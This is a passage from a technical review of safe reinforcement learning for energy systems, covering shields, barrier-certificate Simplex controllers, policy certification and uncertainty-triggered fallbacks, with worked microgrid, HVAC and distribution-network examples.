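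Suppose the microgrid's backup starts the generator and keeps it running, and the generator can carry the whole load. The states with the generator running and at least 20 kWh in the battery then form an invariant set, because the battery no longer has to discharge. With the generator off, a state is recoverable if the battery can last until the generator starts:

20 kWh + 40 kW × 0.25 h = 30 kWh

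The shield should allow an action only if it leads to a recoverable state. The agent may therefore wait another quarter-hour at 40 kWh, but not at 39 kWh.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. If the backup could also disconnect half the load, 25 kWh would be enough. An unrecoverable state therefore differs from a supercritical state in Hans and colleagues' gas turbine, because no policy could recover from a supercritical one. A shield with a weak backup has to rule out many states that a better controller could have handled.

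### Solving a game in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before the agent starts learning. It treats safety as a game between the control system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any outcome the model allows. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the control system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

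To find it, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. For the microgrid, with the charge in steps of 10 kWh, the calculation is short:

1. The states with 10 kWh are unsafe, so the algorithm leaves them out from the start.
2. At 20 kWh with the generator off, both waiting and starting the generator lead to 10 kWh. The algorithm removes this state.
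3. At 30 kWh with the generator off, waiting leads to the state it has just removed, but starting the generator leads to 20 kWh with the generator running. The state stays in the set, and the shield blocks waiting there.

If the load could be anything up to 60 kW, the environment would pick 60 kW and the threshold would rise to 35 kWh.

Alshiekh and colleagues' energy example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. The game had 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute. Agents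 learned the best policy for saving heating energy with or without the shield, but they learned it much sooner with it.

Such a shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing choices also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. In both cases, the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, it could lead to a state where a breach is unavoidable.

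The agent generally needs to observe the shield's internal state as well as the plant's for learning to converge reliably. In the tank, the shield's state includes how long the valve has held its setting. Without that information, the agent would find that closing the valve at a given water level sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

The model also has to include everything the real plant might do. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow. The game offers no protection in that case, because any departure from the model counts as a win for the control system.

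### Systems that drift and jump

Many energy devices are *hybrid systems*, which combine gradual change with sudden jumps. In a power converter, for example, voltage and current change continuously until a switch flips. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible states into small cells and solves the safety game on them, which requires knowing which cells an action can lead to. Exact methods calculate this by bounding all possible movements, which is slow. The paper instead simulates the action from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. Building a shield for a bouncing-ball test problem took 19 minutes this way, compared with 41 hours using the exact method.

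Simulation from a few points can miss a transition, so the result is not a proof. The group tested each shield on a million runs in which it corrected an agent that acted at random. With adequate settings they found no violations, which in most test cases gave 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. One of these cases was an industrial converter that raises 10 V to 15 V and has to stay within 0.5 V of its target. If each run lasted 120 microseconds, the period over which the paper scores this converter, a million runs would cover only two minutes of operation.

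In the converter tests, with coarse cells and two sample points per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed the million-run test. With three or four points, it found that no safe strategy existed on the same cells. The method had produced the first shield only because its sampling missed some transitions.

Brorholt and colleagues also compared adding the shield before training with adding it afterwards. In a cruise-control task, the agent that trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than the agent that received it afterwards. An agent that trains without the shield can learn to rely on actions that the shield will later block.

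The number of cells limits this method. Halving the cell width multiplies that number by four with two variables and by 64 with six. The shield needs only the variables that affect safety, so the method can handle a battery and a generator, but not a large network with many interacting voltages.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Solar output, demand and equipment faults are partly random. A shield that blocks every action with any chance of causing a later breach might leave the agent with almost no choice. *Probabilistic shields* tolerate some risk. A common type, the δ-shield, allows an action if

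δ × (lowest achievable risk after the action) ≤ lowest achievable risk now

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action that at most doubles the minimum risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this rule doesn't limit the total risk. In its example, the agent faces three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of failure. It can avoid the first two but not the last, so the lowest achievable risk is 10%. Accepting the first hazard raises the risk to 19%, which the shield allows. The shield then allows the second for the same reason, which raises the total to 27.1%. With twenty avoidable hazards, the shield would allow all of them and the total would be 89%.

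Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and avoid interfering with every policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and each day is either cloudy or windless, with equal probability. On either kind of day, the agent can take a gamble that is certain to cause an outage. An agent that gambles only on cloudy days meets the limit, as does one that gambles only on windless days, but an agent that gambles on both always fails. On a cloudy day, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on a windless one. If it allows both gambles, the third agent exceeds the limit, and if it blocks either, it interferes with an agent that met the limit. The same argument works for any limit above 0% and below 100%.

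The shield therefore has to assume how the agent would have acted in situations that didn't occur. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst and enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more actions than a shield with no tolerance for risk.

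As a compromise, Heck and colleagues start with the strictest shield and add decisions from the agent's logs one at a time. They keep each decision only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since an unimportant decision added early can use up the risk budget. The shield must also stay fixed during an episode. If it were updated partway through, it would allow the gamble on a cloudy day and, starting again from the same shield, allow the other gamble on a windless day.

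These calculations need the true probabilities, which plant operators rarely have. *ProSh* (2025) instead learns an estimate of future safety costs and uses it to adjust how likely the agent is to choose each action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates a safe set from one batch of data and certifies it with another, so the set isn't tested on the data used to build it.

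### Simulating the backup before every step

A plant visits only a small fraction of its possible states, so computing a shield for all of them can waste a lot of effort. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state that is about to occur. At each step, *model predictive shielding* works as follows:

1. Predict the state that the agent's action would lead to.
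2. Simulate the backup controller from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without breaking a limit, carry out the agent's action. Otherwise, use the backup's action for this step.

When the microgrid's battery holds 30 kWh, waiting would lower it to 20 kWh with the generator still off. In the simulation, the backup then starts the generator, but the battery drops to 10 kWh before the generator is running, so the shield blocks that choice and starts the generator now. Fifteen minutes later, the generator is running and the battery holds 20 kWh. The agent can then take over again, for example to charge the battery with spare generator power, but the shield would still block it from turning the generator off.

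The proof that this is safe works by induction. Suppose the present state is recoverable, meaning that the backup can safely reach the invariant set from it within the horizon. There are two cases:

- The shield passes the agent's action. It has just checked that the next state is recoverable.
- The shield refuses the action and the backup acts. The backup already has a safe path from the present state to the invariant set, and the next state is the next point on that path, so it is recoverable too. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup keeps it there.

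In both cases the next state is recoverable, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe. The proof does not depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds from the first day of training. However, it requires a perfect, deterministic model and a recoverable starting state. If someone switched on the shield when the battery held 25 kWh and the generator was off, the shield could not prevent the breach.

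Bastani's backup uses a recovery policy to bring the system to the invariant set and a simpler controller to keep it there. Only the simpler controller needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network because the shield simulates it before relying on it. If the network is poor, the shield blocks more of the agent's actions, but the system stays safe.

Bastani tested this on a cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The agent had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, and all were safe with it. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because the shield kept it inside the invariant set.

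Computation per step grows in proportion to N. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can stop it and use the backup, which is always safe under the method's assumptions. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that later versions of the method, including a robust one for random systems, still need a description of the safe states.

### Simplex and barrier certificates

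In the Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stays in control as long as the trusted controller could still take over safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the trusted controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. It can be slow or expensive to run, provided it keeps the system safe.

Some Simplex systems decide when to switch by computing all the states the plant could reach in the next control period, which is too slow for many power inverters. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) replaces this step with a polynomial that is quick to evaluate. The paper uses it to protect the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid. The backup was a droop controller, and the agent was a neural network trained to control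 the same voltage. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds.

#### The certificate

A *barrier certificate* is a function h that assigns a number to every state x. It is negative at every unsafe state, and while the backup controls the plant it satisfies

ḣ + σ(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When h reaches zero, this condition requires ḣ to be zero or positive, so h can't become negative. Every state with h above zero is therefore recoverable.

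For a simple example, let v be the voltage's deviation from its reference in percent, and suppose the droop controller reduces it at a rate proportional to its size, so v̇ = −kv. A suitable certificate is

h = 1 − (v/3)²

The barrier function equals 1 at the reference voltage and 0 at the 3% limit. Under the backup controller, its rate of change is 2kv²/9, which is never negative, so the backup can't push the voltage across the limit.

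The real certificates also depend on currents and on the other devices in the microgrid. Damare and colleagues started from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system settles, and used an optimiser to enlarge the region it covered. Their certificates for three versions of the microgrid had 41, 67 and 92 terms.

#### Switching to the backup

The certificate guarantees safety only under the backup, and the agent may well push h towards zero. The shield therefore predicts h at the end of the next control period, η, if the agent's action u goes ahead. It uses a Taylor expansion with n derivatives:

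ĥ(x, u) = h + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The plant model supplies the derivatives. The terms left out can add up to no more than

λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| · ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

where the maximum covers all states within the plant's operating bounds. The backup takes over if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

or if the state is close enough to an operating bound to cross it within one period. The second condition is necessary because λ is valid only inside those bounds.

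Suppose h is 0.100 and the agent's action reduces it by 20 per second. In one period of 3.2 milliseconds, h would fall by 0.064, to 0.036. If λ is 0.010, the lowest possible value is 0.026, so the agent stays in control. One period later, h is 0.036 and the same action would take it to −0.028, so the backup takes over while h is still positive.

The safety proof has a small gap. It uses ĥ − λ as a lower limit on h throughout the control period, but the formula gives h only at the end of the period. In principle, h could drop below zero and recover within those 3.2 milliseconds. Calculating the lowest value of the Taylor polynomial over the whole period would close the gap.

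#### Switching back

The agent regains control when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

and the state is at least m periods' worth of movement away from every operating bound. This makes it likely that the agent can stay in control for at least m periods, which avoids rapid switching. With h = 0.050 and changing by 5 per second, the test gives 0.048 for m = 3, so the agent returns. For m = 4 it gives 0.064, so the backup continues.

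Damare and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic that doesn't affect safety. But in their written switching logic, the step that returns control tests only the state, not the agent's first proposed action. An implementation should also apply the forward test to that action.

#### Results on the simulator

The group tested the system on RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses to model electrical equipment. To see whether the shield intervened too early, they replaced the agent with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over at 0.4921 kV on average, just below the limit of 0.4944 kV and about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded it.

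They also compared how long the agent and the droop controller took to bring the voltage to within 0.001 kV of its reference.

| Microgrid | Neural controller | Droop controller |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

The backup never had to intervene in these runs, so the shield didn't reduce the agent's performance. The agent's training probably helped, because its reward included a penalty of 1,000 for any action that would have triggered a switch to the backup. When the group deliberately gave the agent misleading inputs, the agent broke the voltage limit only when the shield was off.

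The proof applies to the mathematical model used to derive the certificate. Voltages in the simulator differed from that model by up to 0.21%. This is less than the 0.46% margin at which the backup took over, but the proof does not account for the difference or for noise. The battery also had to stay in discharging mode, because charging follows different equations. A later paper, cited in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), extends barrier-certificate Simplex to approximate and hybrid dynamics.

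Network delay made the agent's commands arrive one control period late. The shield checked each command inside the simulator, so the delay probably affected performance more than safety. A shortage of computing time could be more serious if it slowed the backup controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses this by designing several backup controllers for different sampling periods, with a rule for switching between them.

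### Certifying the agent after training

If someone could prove that the trained policy is safe, the plant might not need a shield. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, attempted such a proof for a simulated group of eight houses in Morocco. Every ten minutes, the agent chose heating and cooling set-points for eight zones. They wanted to prove that if all the zones start between 20 and 26 °C, they stay in that range.

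Their argument extends results from recorded states to the states around them. Suppose every possible state lies close to one in the data, and a small difference in the present state can change the next temperature by at most r. If every recorded next temperature is at least r inside the comfort band, then every possible next temperature is inside the band too. The safety buffer r adds up the effects of four kinds of difference, each of which is a sensitivity multiplied by the largest gap in the data:

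| Source of difference | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| Room temperatures | 0.372 °C |
| Weather, occupancy and other inputs | 0.277 °C |
| The policy's response | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances | 0.016 °C |
| Total | 0.997 °C |

The theorem requires r to be less than 3 °C, half the width of the comfort band. Ziadi and colleagues report the difference between 3 °C and r, 2.003 °C, as the safety margin, but this doesn't mean that the rooms stay 2 °C away from the limits. The theorem also requires all the recorded next temperatures to lie between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. To support this, the paper reports that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year, which is a weaker condition.

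A more serious problem is that the group measured gaps in the data by taking the largest distance from any recorded state to its nearest neighbour. Suppose a room's recorded temperatures are 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C. The largest distance to a nearest neighbour is 0.01 °C, even though there are no data between 21.01 and 24.00 °C. By this measure, the paper's largest gap for room temperatures is 0.0107 °C. Covering every combination of eight temperatures that closely would require more than 10¹⁹ data points, but a simulated year has only 52,560 steps. The certificate is therefore evidence about conditions similar to those in the simulation, but it doesn't prove safety across the whole comfort range.

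The paper's main performance results also come from a different policy than the certified one. The original policy used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller but left at least one zone outside the comfort band in 15.4% of steps. For certification, Ziadi and colleagues retrained it with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. They don't report how much energy the retrained policy used, so the experiment doesn't show that a certified policy can save energy.

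A valid certificate would need almost no computation during operation. But it would offer no protection during training, and any further learning would change the policy and require a new certificate. Certification also provides no fallback if it fails. A shield is more useful for an agent that continues to learn on the plant.

### When the backup is too cautious

A backup designed only for safety can prevent the agent from completing its task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect as *recovery regret*. For each state where the backup takes over, they compare the best achievable return with the return from taking the backup's action and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret is the average difference, counting states where the agent keeps control as zero.

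One solution is to search for a better safe action before using the backup. A planner looks several steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward, using the agent's Q-values to estimate the reward after the last step. The ordinary backup must be able to recover from every state in the plan. The shield carries out the first action and chooses again at the next step. If the planner finds no safe sequence, the ordinary backup acts, so the safety argument is unchanged.

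Suppose the microgrid has 38 kWh in its battery and the generator is off. Waiting would leave 28 kWh, which is too little, so an ordinary shield starts the generator. If 20 kW of the load comes from water pumps that can pause, a planner could turn them off for 15 minutes instead. The battery would then hold 33 kWh, and the backup could still start the generator in time, even with the full load. This avoids burning diesel for at least one more step, which could help if the sun is about to come out.

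Banerjee and colleagues compared the two shields on eight simulated navigation tasks with moving obstacles. Their results table shows an average of about 21 interventions per episode with the planner and 90 without it, a reduction of 76%. (The text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1.) In one of the hardest tasks, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The ordinary backup kept pushing it back from the first opening, and most agents never learned to get through. Their average return was −0.9, compared with 13.0 for agents with the planner. The benefit varied considerably between tasks, and in one the planner reduced interventions only from 145 to 105.

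A better backup policy would also give the agent more freedom. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup alongside the agent, so the set of states the shield classifies as safe can grow as the backup improves. But the shield may allow unsafe actions early in training, when its estimates are still poor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a recovery shield with a statistical model of the plant. An existing thermostat or droop controller has a clear advantage over a learned backup because engineers can analyse it before learning begins.

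Like the original method, the planner requires a perfect, deterministic model, but it needs much more computation. Looking five steps ahead took an average of 0.4 seconds whenever the shield intervened, using unoptimised code on a single processor core. That delay is negligible for a microgrid scheduler that acts every fifteen minutes, but it would last 125 control periods for Damare and colleagues' inverter, where the voltage could exceed its limit within three periods.

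## How can uncertainty trigger the fallback?

Model predictive shielding and barrier certificates protect a plant only to the extent that their model of it is accurate. A shield can also monitor the agent and hand control to the backup when conditions differ too much from the agent's training data. This monitoring is needed because a neural network outputs a set-point for any input, without indicating whether the input is unfamiliar. For example, a network trained on mild winters still outputs a definite set-point on a night of −20 °C.

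### Which uncertainty matters

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the system, such as wind and demand, and *epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), the distinction is that more information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose an agent trades electricity with a battery next to a wind turbine. On a gusty evening it might earn €20 or €100, and thousands of similar evenings in its training data haven't narrowed that range. Handing over to the backup wouldn't help, because the backup would face the same wind. Now suppose the wind is steady, but the site has just added chargers for thirty electric vans. The agent has never seen this load, so its estimate of the evening's earnings may be badly wrong, even if the range it predicts is narrow. The safer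 choice is now the backup, a priority rule that works at any load.

Only epistemic uncertainty shows that the agent is facing conditions it hasn't learned to handle. A trigger based on the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would switch to the fallback on gusty evenings, when switching doesn't help, and might miss the vans. Aleatoric uncertainty still matters for other decisions, such as how much charge to hold in reserve.

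### Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Training brings their answers together where there is plenty of data, but the answers spread out elsewhere because nothing makes them agree. The size of the spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

*Dropout* produces a spread of answers from one network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's neurons, records the answer and repeats this with other selections. Training one network takes less computation than training several, but the answers all come from variants of the same trained network, so they probably share the same error more often than answers from separate networks do.

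A *Gaussian process* makes its predictions by comparing the present conditions x with the conditions X in past data. A function k, the kernel, measures how similar two sets of conditions are, and K contains the similarities among the past ones. Ignoring measurement noise, the variance of the prediction is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

With a single past measurement at a distance d and the most common kernel, the variance of the prediction is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) times the variance before any data. The length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the measurement was at 20 °C and ℓ is 2 °C, the variance at 21 °C is 22% of the original. At 26 °C it is more than 99.9%, so the prediction there is hardly better than one made without data.

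The Gaussian process's formula for uncertainty uses the conditions of past measurements but not their results. If a boiler loses a third of its power, the model's uncertainty at familiar temperatures will stay the same until someone refits it. Exact calculation also becomes slow with large datasets, because the work grows with the cube of the number of data points.

### Disagreement among critics on a distribution network

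*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) combines an ensemble with dropout. The agent runs a simulated distribution network, the local lines that carry power from a substation to customers. The larger of two test networks has 907 nodes, 51 solar plants, 102 controllable generators, 13 batteries, ten capacitor banks and a transformer with adjustable voltage. Each action consists of 286 numbers.

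The agent's actor network proposes an action, and several critic networks estimate its return. Zhang's critics estimate the whole distribution of possible returns, whereas an ordinary critic estimates only the average, called the Q-value. The return includes both operating cost and penalties for breaking voltage and line limits. On the smaller power network, five critics with four dropout passes each produce twenty distributions for every proposed action.

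If P₁ to P_B are those distributions and P* is their average, the two uncertainties are

epistemic = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²  and  aleatoric = (1/B) Σ variance of P_b

W is the Wasserstein distance. To compute its square for two distributions with equally likely outcomes, sort the outcomes, pair worst with worst and best with best, and average the squared gaps. Averaging the paired outcomes across critics gives P*. In this example there are two critics and each predicts two equally likely returns:

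| Situation | Critic A | Critic B | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusty evening, familiar load | −14 or −6 | −14 or −6 | 16 | 0 |
| Steady wind, unfamiliar load | −11 or −9 | −15 or −13 | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, P* is −13 or −11, and each critic is 2 away from it at both ends, so the epistemic score is 4. The sum is 16 for the familiar evening and 5 for the unfamiliar one, so a trigger based on the sum would wrongly rank the familiar evening higher.

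Critics trained on the same data can end up nearly identical, so Zhang adds a term to the training objective that favors differences between them. The scores then depend on the ensemble as well as the situation, so each trained agent needs its own threshold.

During training, the agent instead receives a bonus for trying actions with high epistemic uncertainty scores, because it can learn the most from them, and the backup doesn't intervene. The fallback therefore protects the energy network only after training, so training should take place in a simulator.

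The backup is an *optimal power flow*, an optimiser that finds the cheapest settings for the generators, batteries and other devices within the network's limits. It replaces the exact power-flow equations with simpler ones that a solver can handle reliably. It plans for only one step, so nothing in its objective rewards saving battery charge for the evening peak. The trigger does not check that the present state is recoverable.

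### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from states that the agent didn't train on:

1. Compare the agent with a reference policy, the best available for those conditions. Record how much more the agent breaks the limits over the rest of the episode (the constraint-cost gap) and how much reward it loses (the reward gap).
2. Keep only the *critical* states, where the agent did clearly worse. In the closed-loop tests, these came from artificial load surges, lost solar output, price spikes and similar stresses.
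3. Compute the epistemic score of the agent's action in each critical state.
4. Choose a miss tolerance ε, and set the threshold at the ε-quantile of those scores, so that a share ε of them lies below it.

In operation, the backup acts whenever the score is at or above the threshold.

Suppose ten critical states have scores from 1 to 10. With ε = 20%, the threshold is 3. The backup would act in the eight states that score 3 or more and miss the two that score 1 and 2. If the threshold were lowered to 2, the backup would miss only one critical state, but it would also run in every ordinary state that scores between 2 and 3.

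### Detection and harm

Zhang compared the score with four simpler novelty detectors, each using a different measure of how far present conditions are from the training data. The second column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal episode scores higher than a normal one. The third gives the share of normal episodes that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. The last two give rank correlations with the reward gap and the constraint-cost gap, where 1 means the score ranks the episodes in the same order as the gap and 0 means no relation. The critics' detection figures are for an ensemble of eleven.

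| Score | Detection | False alarms | Correlation with reward gap | Correlation with constraint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' disagreement | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The ensemble is hardly worth the effort for detection alone. With five critics instead of eleven, its false-alarm rate rises to 7.8%, higher than the rates of three of the four simpler methods.

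The correlations are a better argument for it. The novelty detectors find unusual episodes but don't predict which ones will go badly, because distance from the training data doesn't measure consequences. An unusually sunny Sunday may be far from the data but harmless. Zhang's critics predict returns, so they disagree most where the unfamiliar condition could change the outcome. Still, a correlation of 0.46 with limit violations is moderate, and many harmful episodes must have had middling scores.

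With a 10% miss tolerance, the backup ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes. In critical states, it closed 94.0% of the constraint-cost gap and 90.7% of the reward gap. With a 20% tolerance, the backup ran in 61.5% of episodes and closed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap.

Choosing episodes at random gives a baseline for judging how much the score contributes. If the backup closed the gap completely wherever it ran, running it in a random 75.8% of episodes would leave 24.2% of the gap, whereas the uncertainty trigger left 6.0%. At the looser setting, random choice would leave 38.5%, whereas the uncertainty trigger left 12.0%. So the score does find the harmful episodes, but a good part of the protection comes from running the backup most of the time.

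On the larger network, an offline predictive controller used as a reference broke no limits and earned an average reward of −16.53, while the agent's best reward in a comparison of penalty weights was −17.58. The main argument for using the agent here is that, once trained, it computes actions faster than an optimiser, but this advantage shrinks with every episode in which the optimiser has to take over.

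### What the calibration controls

The threshold sets only the share of critical calibration states that the trigger misses. False alarms don't affect it, because the calculation uses only states where the agent performed badly. In the example with ten scores, adding a thousand ordinary states would leave the threshold at 3, whether ten or nine hundred of them scored above it. The harm from a false alarm depends on the backup. At the multi-energy site, the trained agent's loss was 5.5% below the priority rule's, so a trigger that ran the rule in half of all ordinary steps would give up roughly half of that improvement.

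The miss rate on ten states is also too optimistic as a forecast for the next one. If an eleventh critical state comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the third-lowest calibration score is therefore 3/11, or 27%, and not 20%. *Conformal* methods correct for this. With n calibration states, they choose the highest threshold for which

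(missed calibration states + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

A threshold of 3 gives 3/11, which is too high, so the threshold should be 2, which gives 2/11, or 18%. Ten states are too few to guarantee a tolerance of 5%, because even a threshold that misses none of them gives 1/11, or 9%. To meet that tolerance, the backup would have to run all the time. Nineteen states would be just enough, and with several hundred, the correction hardly matters.

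*NL2RCtrl* (2026) states two conditions for the general version, conformal risk control. The calibration cases and the future case must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. The most cautious setting must also meet the risk target in every case. For a shield, that setting is running the backup all the time, so a conformal threshold can't make up for a backup that sometimes fails.

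Exchangeability is the harder condition for an energy system to meet. Hours of the same day resemble each other, so 240 hourly states from ten hot days are much weaker evidence than states from 240 separate days. A threshold set on winter data may not hold in summer. The trigger is meant to catch new conditions, and the newest ones are the least like the calibration set. If Zhang's critical states come from load surges and price spikes, the 10% tolerance applies only to similar surges and spikes. It doesn't cover an ageing cable that slowly changes the network, where the critics may all make the same outdated prediction. Some conformal methods adjust the threshold after each miss, but in a power network that miss may already have caused an outage.

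Outside energy, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal calibration to decide when a robot should switch to its fallback controller to avoid spilling a bottle. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a safe policy to set how far a new policy may depart from it. This method would suit a site with years of logs from its old controller.

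Two energy applications are less directly related to shields because neither sets the point at which a learning agent hands over to its backup. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) applies the idea to battery trading at the hourly prices of PJM, a large American grid operator. It limits the risk of unusually large financial losses, while the battery's physical limits are separate constraints in the optimiser. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) is about screening networks for lines that would overload if one component failed.

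### CLUE: back to the rules when every plan is uncertain

An agent that plans with a learned model allows a finer response than switching straight to the backup, because it can first look for another plan that it is more certain about. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, built a system called CLUE that does this for a simulated five-zone office. (Google uses a comparable confidence filter in its data-centre cooling.)

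The group first examined how a learned model of the building goes wrong. An ensemble of neural networks trained on more than three years of data predicted the next room temperature with an average error of 0.29 °C, but the error was consistently over 1 °C in rooms above 32 °C, which the data hardly covered. Even with nearly four years of similar data, 2.1% of predictions were off by more than 2 °C. Between 68% and 89% of these large errors directly followed another. A building can absorb one bad 15-minute prediction, but several in a row will make the occupants cold.

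CLUE uses a Gaussian process instead, with initial kernel settings learned from other buildings. Every fifteen minutes it works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 candidate plans, each 20 steps long, and predict the temperatures they lead to.
2. Discard every plan whose first action has an uncertainty above the threshold.
3. If any plans are left, combine them, giving most weight to those with a high total of γᵗ(reward − 0.01 × uncertainty), and carry out the first action.
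4. If none are left, use the building's ordinary rule-based controller for this step.

An engineer chooses a tolerable prediction error in degrees, and a program uses past predictions to set the uncertainty threshold above which new ones are flagged. If ten past predictions had an uncertainty above some value and six of them were wrong by more than the tolerance, flagging everything above that value catches six errors and raises four false alarms, a net gain of two. The program picks the value with the largest net gain. For a tolerance of 1 °C, the threshold was 0.8 in Pittsburgh, 0.9 in New York and 1.4 in Tucson, so a value from one building can't simply be copied to another.

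Unlike Zhang's rule, this one takes false alarms into account, but it counts a missed error as no worse than a false alarm and doesn't set a miss rate. Ding and colleagues also calibrated the threshold on the same seven days of data they had used to tune the model. A model's errors are usually smaller on data it has learned from than on new data, so separate days would have been a better test.

The quality of the flags varied a good deal over the following month. In Pittsburgh in July, they caught 99.9% of errors above 1 °C, but only 5.6% of flags were correct. Large errors were so rare that the false alarms still took up only about 4% of steps. In January, 77% of flags were correct, but they missed about a third of the large errors, and a missed error in winter would leave the rooms cold.

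On one January day that the group plotted in detail, the rules took over in 26 of 85 steps. That afternoon, a version of CLUE without the fallback turned the heating off too early because its model overestimated how long the rooms would stay warm. The model then underestimated the heat needed to recover, and the rooms were outside the comfort range for 135 minutes. With the fallback, the rules replaced two actions between 16:00 and 21:00. This kept the rooms comfortable and at temperatures covered by the model's training data, so its later predictions were accurate again.

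Across three cities, CLUE averaged 12% fewer comfort violations than earlier systems that plan with a learned model, but used slightly more energy. Its performance levelled off after seven days of data from the building, whereas the ensemble needed about 300 days to reach its best. In Pittsburgh, tightening the threshold cut violations by about a seventh and raised energy use by less than 1%. These results all come from simulation, and Ding and colleagues note that a real building changes as its equipment wears, so the model would need updating.

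### Uncertainty as a wider safety margin

CLUE checks whether the next prediction is reliable enough, but not whether the rules could still return the building to acceptable conditions afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* combines both checks. Like Bastani's shield, it simulates the agent's action followed by the backup, and requires the simulation to reach an invariant set safely. But it learns the model from data and tracks how uncertainty grows with each simulated step.

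For a limit between a and b, every simulated step must satisfy

a ≤ μ − zσ  and  μ + zσ ≤ b

where μ is the predicted value, σ is its standard deviation and z depends on the risk allowed per step. For a risk of one in 100,000, z is 4.26. Take the islanded microgrid, whose battery must stay above 20 kWh, and suppose the simulation predicts a lowest charge of 24 kWh. If σ is 0.5 kWh, the cautious estimate is 24 − 4.26 × 0.5 = 21.9 kWh, and the agent may go ahead. If σ is 1.5 kWh, it is 17.6 kWh, and the backup takes over. The prediction is the same in both cases.

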